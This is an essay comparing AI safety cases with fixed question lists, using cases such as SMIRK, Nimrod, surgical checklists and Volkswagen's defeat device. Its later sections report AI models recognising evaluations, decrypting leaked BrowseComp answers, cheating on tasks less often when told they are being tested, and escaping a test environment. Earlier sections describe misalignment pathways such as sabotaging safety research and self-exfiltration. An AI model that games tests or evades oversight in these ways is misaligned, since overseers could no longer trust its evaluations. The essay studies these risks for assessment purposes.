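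Confidence of 70 per cent in a safety argument can mean a less than 30 per cent chance of disaster, because the model may be harmless even if one step in the argument is wrong. A developer can also support the same claim with separate arguments. If each of two independent arguments has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. But two arguments that both assume the model did its best in the tests are not independent, because both fail if the model was sandbagging.

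To estimate the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates, with language models as the experts. Others can repeat this procedure, unlike one engineer's hunch. However, models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought the attempt improved the safety case. The figures are probably more useful for finding the weakest step than for deciding whether to release a model.

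### What developers have published

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and OpenAI issued guidelines on them in September 2026. A safety case covers one system, while a safety policy covers all of a company's frontier models. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer has to show that it followed its policy and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, for example why a model just below the company's own danger threshold is safe to release.

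Anthropic has published several risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), as practice for obligations that the company's policy might later impose. They concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in February 2026 and its *Alignment Risk Update*, on the model Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

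A longer report, at 186 pages, appeared in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post explaining the report, lists three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It does not list help with hacking. The report describes the situation on 15 July 2026, when Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which the company used only internally.

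The part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, comes closest to the tree in the cyber template. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might, for example, do deliberately poor work on safety research, hide a way into the company's code for later models, or copy itself to outside computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August then sets out eight claims:

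1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Anthropic would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
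7. Its list of threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineers a misaligned model is low.

Several claims have numbered sub-claims with their own evidence. These headings are easier to dispute than those in the February report, where the heading for Claim 1 was just "Prior expectations".

Anthropic treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as roughly the product of three factors: how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would then do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. A risk can therefore be small even if one factor is large. For instance, Anthropic has already seen some misalignment in its models but argues that it would do little harm.

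Claim 1 matters more than the others. Covert capabilities are a model's ability to evade the company's monitoring. Anthropic has seen no serious misalignment, which is good evidence that there is none if models have little of this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have a lot. In that case, several other claims weaken too.

This matters when the three factors are multiplied. If each is 10 per cent, the risk is 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that Claim 1 is false, and each factor would then be 50 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 0.7 per cent, seven times the original figure. These numbers are invented, but any assessor who multiplies the factors without asking what they have in common will underestimate the risk.

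Anthropic devotes a section to limitations, which serve as defeaters. For example, models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. The blog post mentions a more immediate gap, which is that when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident at the UK's AI Security Institute that involved its model Mythos 5. The post also describes the support for Claim 7 as little more than the company's best effort to think of every pathway.

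As another weakness, Axios cited Anthropic's statement that it was less confident in an assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. A test that every new model passes cannot support a claim that a model is incapable. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed the argument using only Anthropic's report.

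### Does the argument start too late?

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, argue that frontier developers use only half of the method they have borrowed, because they call a model safe when their tests find nothing wrong with it. In the cyber template, nearly all the evidence concerns the finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step.

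Feakins and colleagues add that people who promote safety cases for AI usually point to their use in aviation and nuclear power. If AI developers leave out the methods those industries use, that history is no longer a reason to trust their safety cases.

In those industries, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they cannot, they make it less likely or less harmful, and someone takes responsibility for accepting the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues apply this to a model that might help someone make weapons. The developer would start with the training data, which contains the dangerous knowledge. Because the data is too large to clean completely, the developer would train the model to refuse requests for that knowledge and then add further safeguards. The developer would record each decision in the safety case.

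For hacking, the developer would have to say whether it considered leaving some material out of the training data, and explain its decision. The cyber template does not require this, so a developer that never thought about hacking until the week before release could still complete it if the model failed the exercises.

As Lee and colleagues point out, engineers build an engine to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after training it, so tests on the finished model are bound to count for more. Hacking ability also overlaps with the programming skill that customers pay for, so a developer could hardly remove it at the source without damaging the product. Even so, a developer should keep a dated record of the data and training method it chose. It made those choices even if it could not predict the result, and the record would give an assessor something to check besides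 test scores.

### Does the format harm reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He expects that researchers who have to write a safety case will look for reasons why the model is safe, a form of confirmation bias that will harm their judgement. According to Feakins and colleagues, he would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. He also worries that researchers are designing tests for safety cases that nobody would act on if they revealed a danger.

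Greenblatt also doubts that companies will reach high assurance in time. To make a strong safety case for the gravest risks, a company would need security good enough to keep out the most capable states and solid grounds for believing that its model is not scheming (behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise). If very powerful AI arrives within about four years, he thinks companies are unlikely to achieve either, or to slow down voluntarily because they can't. He expects a less demanding safety case to have only a small effect on companies, especially the less responsible ones.

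Defenders of the format reply that developers already argue for safety whenever they cite a low test score as reassurance. Goemans and colleagues think that writing the argument out, even imperfectly, makes the reasoning more rigorous and shows critics exactly where they disagree. Joshua Clymer, who led an early paper on AI safety cases, says that working on them has improved his thinking by drawing his attention to failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once many people use a model.

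To counter bias, Barrett and colleagues propose giving people inside and outside the company the explicit job of finding flaws in the case. Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's complaint describes bad safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". They think that for a good safety case, developers collect evidence about risks from the start of development.

These replies work only if someone challenges the safety case. A developer that writes one only for internal use has the bias that Greenblatt describes but lacks critics who might correct it. Outside critics can help a biased but honest author, provided they see enough of the evidence to know what is missing.

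The two sides are closer on timing than they seem. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and Clymer does not expect high assurance against dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years. They disagree about whether safety cases are still worth using. If a regulator can block a release, a developer's failure to write a convincing case is useful because it keeps the model off the market. Otherwise, the developer may release the model anyway, and a frank account of the dangers would be more useful than a strained argument for safety. Greenblatt prefers risk reports for this reason. Anthropic calls its documents risk reports, but all eight of its claims about misalignment in August were reassuring.

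## What each finds when the developer is honest or careless

Researchers in Sweden have tried both instruments on the same AI system, SMIRK. This research prototype, which runs only in a driving simulator, brakes a car automatically when a pedestrian is in its path. Its radar detects an object on a collision course. A neural network then checks the camera image for a person, and a filter rejects images that differ too much from those the network was trained on. In 2021 a team assessed SMIRK with the ALTAI question list, and in 2022 an overlapping team published a full safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians.

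### SMIRK under ALTAI

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) imagined a supplier, "Company X", that develops SMIRK for a large car maker and has to answer ALTAI's questions. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two others revised them with ethics in mind, and the last four checked them from an industrial point of view.

Much of the list did not apply. SMIRK never interacts with the driver directly, so the team set aside the questions about telling users they are dealing with a machine, unhealthy attachment to it, and accessibility for people with disabilities. They also set aside the whole requirement on society and the environment, which they considered too broad for a supplier of one braking system.

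Every question on technical robustness and safety applied, but the team answered most of them by referring to other standards. They decided that certification under the car industry's cybersecurity standard would cover penetration testing, and under two safety standards, most of the questions on general safety. They concluded that appropriate safety and security certification "would be sufficient for ALTAI". For a company that already has to meet those standards, ALTAI adds little on safety. The team also did not need ALTAI to find SMIRK's main hazard, because they knew from a separate workshop that the car might brake hard for something that was not a person and be hit from behind.

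The questions did get the team to look beyond the braking itself. The team planned for outside experts to check whether an attacker could corrupt the training data, and wanted elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children to have a say in which data the company collected.

### SMIRK's safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 artefacts, including a description of the roads the car will use, the test results and a log of the system's errors. The team started from two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for a "ghost" such as a traffic cone. Missing a pedestrian could be fatal, but the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do nothing if the car brakes by itself at speed.

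The team then set numerical limits. For example, the network could wrongly report a pedestrian (a false positive) in no more than 0.1 per cent of images within 80 metres. Engineers who had not helped to build the network tested it on images the builders had never used, and found false positives in 0.21 per cent, about twice the limit. With the filter switched on, the figure fell to 0.015 per cent.

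The filter also rejected some real people. Within 50 metres, it raised the share of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. SMIRK still passed, because the limit was 7 per cent.

Over nine-tenths of the extra misses caused by the filter were images of a male construction worker. The other test images showed a woman in business clothes or a child, with roughly 69,000 images of each of the three. With the filter on, the number of missed images rose from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker and from 74 to 87 for the woman. A car on a country road could easily meet a construction worker, but the team's discussion of weak spots is about children, partly hidden pedestrians and objects at close range. A reader has to compare rows in a table to discover the problem.

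The team also tested the complete system in simulated drives. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in danger, SMIRK always began to brake at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the brakes barely slowed it. In the other, the person started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the impact. The recognition software worked correctly in both, so the collisions would contradict a claim that a car with SMIRK does not hit pedestrians, but not a claim about the recognition software alone.

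At close range, the filter could not consistently distinguish a cylinder from a person. The team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres, so the car has less protection against ghost braking at that range. They reported this in the error log, one of the 34 artefacts that AMLAS requires.

The safety case therefore revealed specific failures and how large they were, while the ALTAI assessment revealed none. But the ALTAI assessment covered some dangers that the safety case left out. The safety case excluded deliberate attacks and covered only upright pedestrians. SMIRK is not designed to recognise people sitting or lying on the road, which presumably rules out wheelchair users. An honest developer can state such limits openly, as this team did, but a hurried reader may still think the system is safe for everyone.

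The comparison has other weaknesses. Company X is fictional, so its answers describe what a good supplier would do. ALTAI was applied to a system still under development and to more advanced versions that did not exist, but the safety case covered a first working version. That version was limited to clear daylight, rural roads and one pedestrian at a time. The second team could also build on the first team's work. AMLAS is a standard list of artefacts, so the safety case was partly a product of fixed requirements.

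Both teams wanted to find problems and had no product to sell. Even so, Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal liability, and largely removed the record of who had contributed what. A company defending a real product would probably be less frank. SMIRK also has a single purpose, unlike a frontier model.

### A simple model of detection

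An assessor who relies on what the developer submits will find a danger only if the submission covers it, describes it truthfully and reaches a reviewer who notices. As a formula:

P(detection) = P(hazard raised) × P(answer true) × P(reviewer notices)

Each probability is conditional on the previous steps succeeding. A hazard is "raised" if a question or a claim covers it. An answer is "true" if it matches the facts, so a developer who sincerely believes a false answer still fails at this step.

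Suppose a careless developer has a model with one serious danger. An outsider wrote the question list, so the developer's carelessness does not affect the 60 per cent chance that it covers this danger. The developer may tick "yes" without checking, so the chance of a true answer is 70 per cent. A blank or a "no" is easy to spot, so the reviewer notices it 80 per cent of the time. The chance of detecting the danger with the list is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent.

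If the same developer writes a safety case, it has to think of the danger itself, which it does 40 per cent of the time. Its account is again true 70 per cent of the time, and the reviewer finds the weak point in the long argument half the time. The chance of detection therefore falls to 14 per cent. A perfect reviewer would raise it only to 28 per cent, because no reviewer can assess a danger that the developer left out.

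A careful developer does much better with a safety case, because it knows its model better than whoever wrote the list:

| Developer and instrument | Hazard raised | Answer true | Reviewer notices | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, question list | 60% | 70% | 80% | 34% |
| Careless, safety case | 40% | 70% | 50% | 14% |
| Careful, question list | 60% | 95% | 80% | 46% |
| Careful, safety case | 90% | 95% | 70% | 60% |

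All of these numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the ranking, but they show what the ranking depends on. With a careless developer, the list is better as long as it covers more than a quarter of serious dangers. With a careful developer, it would have to cover about four-fifths. A list might cover that much for power presses, which have injured people in the same ways for a century, but probably not for a technology that gains new abilities every few months.

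The model does not account for faults that developers repair because a question prompted them to look, or for hazards that a good reviewer asks about even though the safety case omits them. It also leaves out false alarms, as detection power does.

### Nimrod: a hazard on the list that nobody dealt with

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire were decades old, and the aircraft had a recent safety case that was supposed to find such flaws. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

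BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, so together they made up less than 70 per cent of the hazards. The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was in both.

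The safety case therefore listed the fatal hazard, H73, but nobody had assessed it properly. BAE Systems then gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's team did not read them carefully. When that team dealt with the outstanding hazards, it classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Nimrod involved concealment as well as carelessness. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems "deliberately did not disclose" to its customer how much it had left open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised. One attentive reader with the reports would probably have seen through the concealment, but it worked because the people who should have checked were careless.

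Those responsible for the Nimrod's safety case were careless largely because they assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the manufacturer took four years to produce the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base played no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. The manufacturer handed it over during a slide presentation. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

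A required question such as "How many hazards are still open?" would have made a reviewer much more likely to notice the open hazards, provided that BAE Systems had answered truthfully. The answer would have been a single number, and a reviewer could hardly overlook 40 per cent. A question about fire suppression might also have helped, but only if whoever wrote the list had thought of it.

Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in other military safety cases. Many gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors tended to check whether the authors had followed the process instead of whether the argument was sound. He pointed out that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, saying that auditors focused on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

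Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. A single disaster cannot show how often they fail. When a safety case leads an engineer to reroute a pipe, there is no accident and no inquiry, so successes are much harder to count than failures.

### How often reviewers see a bad argument

QinetiQ did not read the reports, but even a diligent reviewer can miss a lot. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two people separately read three real safety cases, mark any faulty reasoning, and then agree on a combined list. They listed 29 fallacies in the safety case for a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in the one for a preliminary study of European air traffic control as a whole, and 2 in the one for a Swiss plan to bury radioactive waste in clay.

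The most common problem in the first safety case was evidence that did not support the claim. For instance, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one of the four supporting statements concerned validity. The other three were that someone had specified various parts of the training, which can also be true of badly designed training.

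The two reviewers rarely noticed the same fallacies. In the first safety case, one found 15 and the other 18, but they had only 4 in common. Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking a faulty inference that appeared repeatedly. But even without that type of fallacy, they found 13 others between them and agreed on none. In the air traffic study, they had 4 out of 14 in common. Both noticed the mistake of inferring that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

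In those two safety cases, each reviewer found about 50 to 70 per cent of the fallacies that the two found between them. The true share must be lower if both of them missed any, and the small overlap suggests that they did. The 50 per cent chance of noticing in the model is therefore not too pessimistic. However, Greenwell and colleagues judged only the arguments, and a system can be safe even if the argument for it is poor. A reviewer with expert knowledge of air traffic might also have done better than these two, who looked at the form of the reasoning.

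Other features of the study probably made the reviewers' task easier than usual. Greenwell and colleagues chose these three safety cases out of eight because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. For the two air traffic cases, the reviewers read only the argument diagrams, which took up nine pages in one and two in the other. They also assumed that the authors were not trying to deceive anyone.

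"Arguing from ignorance", one of the 33 fallacies in the resulting catalogue, is particularly relevant to frontier models. It means treating a lack of evidence for a danger as proof that there is none. A developer can legitimately cite a search that found nothing only if the search was thorough enough. In an inability argument, thoroughness depends on the quality of the elicitation.

### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

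Greenblatt worried that people who write safety cases look only for reassuring evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has raised a similar concern about the people who read them. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) became a central text in the dispute over whether regulators should rely on safety cases. As Andrew Rae summarised her concern in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Rae and Ladkin, 2014), a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when the regulator should be their adversary.

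If Leveson is right, a safety case makes even a competent reviewer who reads every page less likely to notice a danger. The developer has chosen the claims, their order and the evidence, and the reviewer spends days following that reasoning. A separate list of questions at least gives the reviewer a starting point outside the developer's argument.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Peter Ladkin, the other participant, described the bias as a loop in which a person believes something, acts on it, sees the world accordingly and ends up believing it more strongly. He suspected that much less of this applies to system safety than people had suggested. If the bias were such a big problem, he asked, why did it not affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs for the American aviation authority? Many of them work for the manufacturers, so one would expect them to be biased. But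 they check designs against detailed regulations that somebody else wrote, so their good record, if they have one, may be evidence for fixed requirements as much as against the bias.

The safety researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected some objections to safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development. But they accepted confirmation bias as a credible concern. None of these writers measured how large this bias is. Measuring it would require giving some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, then comparing how many planted faults each group found.

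Leveson also made the stronger claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous however it is regulated, and Britain introduced offshore safety cases in response to a disaster. A fairer test would compare similar platforms under different rules.

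The Nimrod is a better example of what Leveson fears, since nearly everyone involved began by believing that the aircraft was safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. A questionnaire probably would not have prevented this, because people who are certain that an aircraft is safe can tick boxes as thoughtlessly as they write arguments. The inquiry found that the safety case had itself become a "tickbox" exercise.

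### A checklist that saved lives, and the same idea made compulsory

The best evidence on fixed lists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Surgeons already know these hazards, so the list is meant to stop a tired or hurried team from forgetting one.

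*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no separate control group, so other improvements at the hospitals may have contributed to these falls, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Still, a fall of nearly half in the death rate is very large for a list that takes a few minutes to complete.

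The Canadian province of Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed either. These figures are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about a fifth, so they do not prove that the checklists were useless, but they rule out anything close to the earlier result.

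One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals already had a low death rate, which left less room for improvement. Another is that three months may be too short for staff to change their habits. In an editorial published with the study, the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape gave a simpler explanation, that the teams were probably not really using the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in well over 90 per cent of operations, but a nurse can tick every box even if the team never stopped to talk.

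In the model, that is a failure of the second step. The checklist covered the same hazards in Ontario as elsewhere, but a tick no longer reliably meant that someone had done the check. This need not involve fraud, because busy people who have to complete a form may honestly think a routine "yes" is harmless. A regulator that requires AI developers to answer a fixed list of questions should expect some of the same, and should not assume that results from willing participants, such as those in the HLEG's pilot, will hold for them.

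The comparison with surgery has limits. Surgeons perform millions of operations, so researchers can count deaths and learn which items belong on the list. A frontier developer releases a few models a year, and the worst dangers may never have occurred. A surgical team can also correct an oversight immediately, for example by giving a forgotten antibiotic, whereas a developer that discovers a dangerous ability just before release may need months to deal with it.

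### When an omission is easy to see

Even if nobody can check the answers to a fixed requirement, outsiders can see when an answer is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act at least three times that year. The Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments that its own framework called for.

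In that framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that a model escapes human direction. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk, and each tier had its own precautions. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but it gave no tiers in the accompanying documents.

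A reader could find this without access to the models or technical knowledge, because three releases with four categories each should have produced twelve tiers and there were none. A gap in a safety case is usually harder to prove. If a developer leaves loss of control out of its safety case, a critic has to argue that it belongs there, and the developer can reply that it was outside the scope.

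OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with the law. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices align with specific legal requirements. OpenAI had given Astra its highest rating for cyber risk under the older policy, so it had not hidden that danger. The Midas Project replied that the older policy contains no assessment of loss of control. The omission was awkward for OpenAI, which had disclosed in July that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

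The complaint does not show that OpenAI overlooked a danger. The company may have studied loss of control thoroughly without publishing a tier, and it may be right about what the law requires. Requiring an answer still helps, because an assessor who sees that one is missing knows where to ask next.

The duty in this case was also only partly fixed. California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI could be accused of omitting four assessments per model because it had promised four. A company that had promised only two could have been accused of omitting at most two, and a careless company might never have thought of the others. If every developer had to answer the same list, a company could not avoid a question by leaving it out of its own policy.

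## How a deceptive developer passes a known list

A developer that has to answer every question on a known list can still prepare for them. Suppose an assessor publishes a list of questions and a set of hacking exercises, and a developer knows that its model can help a beginner break into a company's network. The developer could lie, for example by writing that an outside team looked for this ability and found nothing. It could train the model to refuse or fail the published exercises while leaving the rest of its hacking ability intact. Or it could submit a weaker version of the model for testing and sell the stronger one.

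### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A car manufacturer in the United States has to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that its vehicles meet the emission limits, and it needs a certificate from the agency before selling them. In the laboratory test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The schedule is public, so manufacturers know exactly what the car will have to do.

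Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The test runs the car on rollers, where the driver doesn't need to steer, so a car that moves at speed with its steering wheel still is probably in a laboratory. During the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

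The cars passed the laboratory test for years. Roughly 482,000 had been sold in the United States since 2008, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*. Researchers at West Virginia University then measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and the results led regulators to investigate. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software, after the EPA had confronted it with emission results, according to MPR News' *Volkswagen used 'defeat device' to skirt emissions rules, EPA says* (2015). EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* also lists larger Audi models, some from as late as 2016.

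Volkswagen had lied in its certification and used software that made its cars run cleaner in the laboratory test than on the road. An inspector who compared the test car with one from a showroom would have found the same engine and the same software. The laboratory figures were real, and anyone who repeated the test would have got them again. The fixed test could not reveal the fraud, but measuring emissions on the road made it obvious, so the remedy was to test differently. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reported that the EPA wrote to all manufacturers that same month to say it was adding evaluations designed to look for such software.

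### Many private attempts, one public score

An AI developer can get a flattering result without any hidden software if it can take a test many times and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that some developers could test several private variants of a model there at once, with no duty to publish the results. Meta tested 27 just before it released Llama 4, not counting any on the separate rankings for images and code. Cohere, a smaller developer where several of the paper's authors worked, submitted four.

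Chatbot Arena measures what people like, which has little to do with safety, but a developer could also pass a safety test by trying many variants and reporting only the best result. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A developer that tests 27 equally dangerous variants, with independent results, has a 94 per cent chance that at least one passes. An assessor who sees only that result cannot tell it from a pass by a safe model. Requiring developers to report every attempt would fix this if they reported honestly.

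The website allowed private testing, and developers have good reasons to compare variants before a release, so the practice alone does not prove an intent to deceive. With Llama 4, Meta also came close to substituting one product for another. Its announcement credited the model's high score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. A reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed this disclosure.

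Test answers can also reach a model without the developer intending it. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a model searching the web can come across them. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

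Leaked answers inflate a model's score. On a test of dangerous abilities, that makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which a deceptive developer would not want. The developer would gain more from leaked questions on a test of good behaviour. If it trains a model to refuse 200 published requests for help with hacking, the model may refuse all 200 and still comply when a user rewords them.

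### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program cars to recognize a test, but an AI model may be able to do this without being programmed to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell which of 746 records came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

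These figures are closer to an upper limit than to a description of normal behaviour, because a model that can identify a test when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from what a particular company's customers write.

Asking a model whether it was being tested can reveal suspicion that reading its answers would miss. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned unprompted that it might be being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. An assessor who only searched the transcripts would have concluded that the newer model was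 less aware of tests. A model may also hold this information internally without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on models' internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

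It is less clear whether recognition changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which two of Anthropic's models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

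In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

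The two findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also revealed that the test was about behaviour. If so, a published list is dangerous because it reveals which behaviour the assessor is looking for. A model trained on text about the list may have learned the test's purpose as well as its questions.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures on how often recognising a test affects a model's choices in the company's own audits. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse, which leaves readers unable to tell which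 way to correct the results.

An honest developer can also pass the list with false answers. Software like Volkswagen's has no innocent purpose, but leaked answers and models that recognise tests can mislead a developer as easily as an assessor. A deceptive developer can exploit this by declining to investigate why its model does so well on the published test. If someone later finds the reason, the developer can say that it did not know.

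### Why clever questions may not help

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, under certain conditions, assessors who suspect tuning cannot catch it by choosing their questions more cleverly.

One thought experiment is a contest between an auditor and a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor can see the model's answers but not the model itself, and wants to know how much the approval rate differs between two groups. After the audit, the company may replace the model. The only restriction is that the new model must give the same answers to the questions the auditor has already asked, because the auditor could ask them again.

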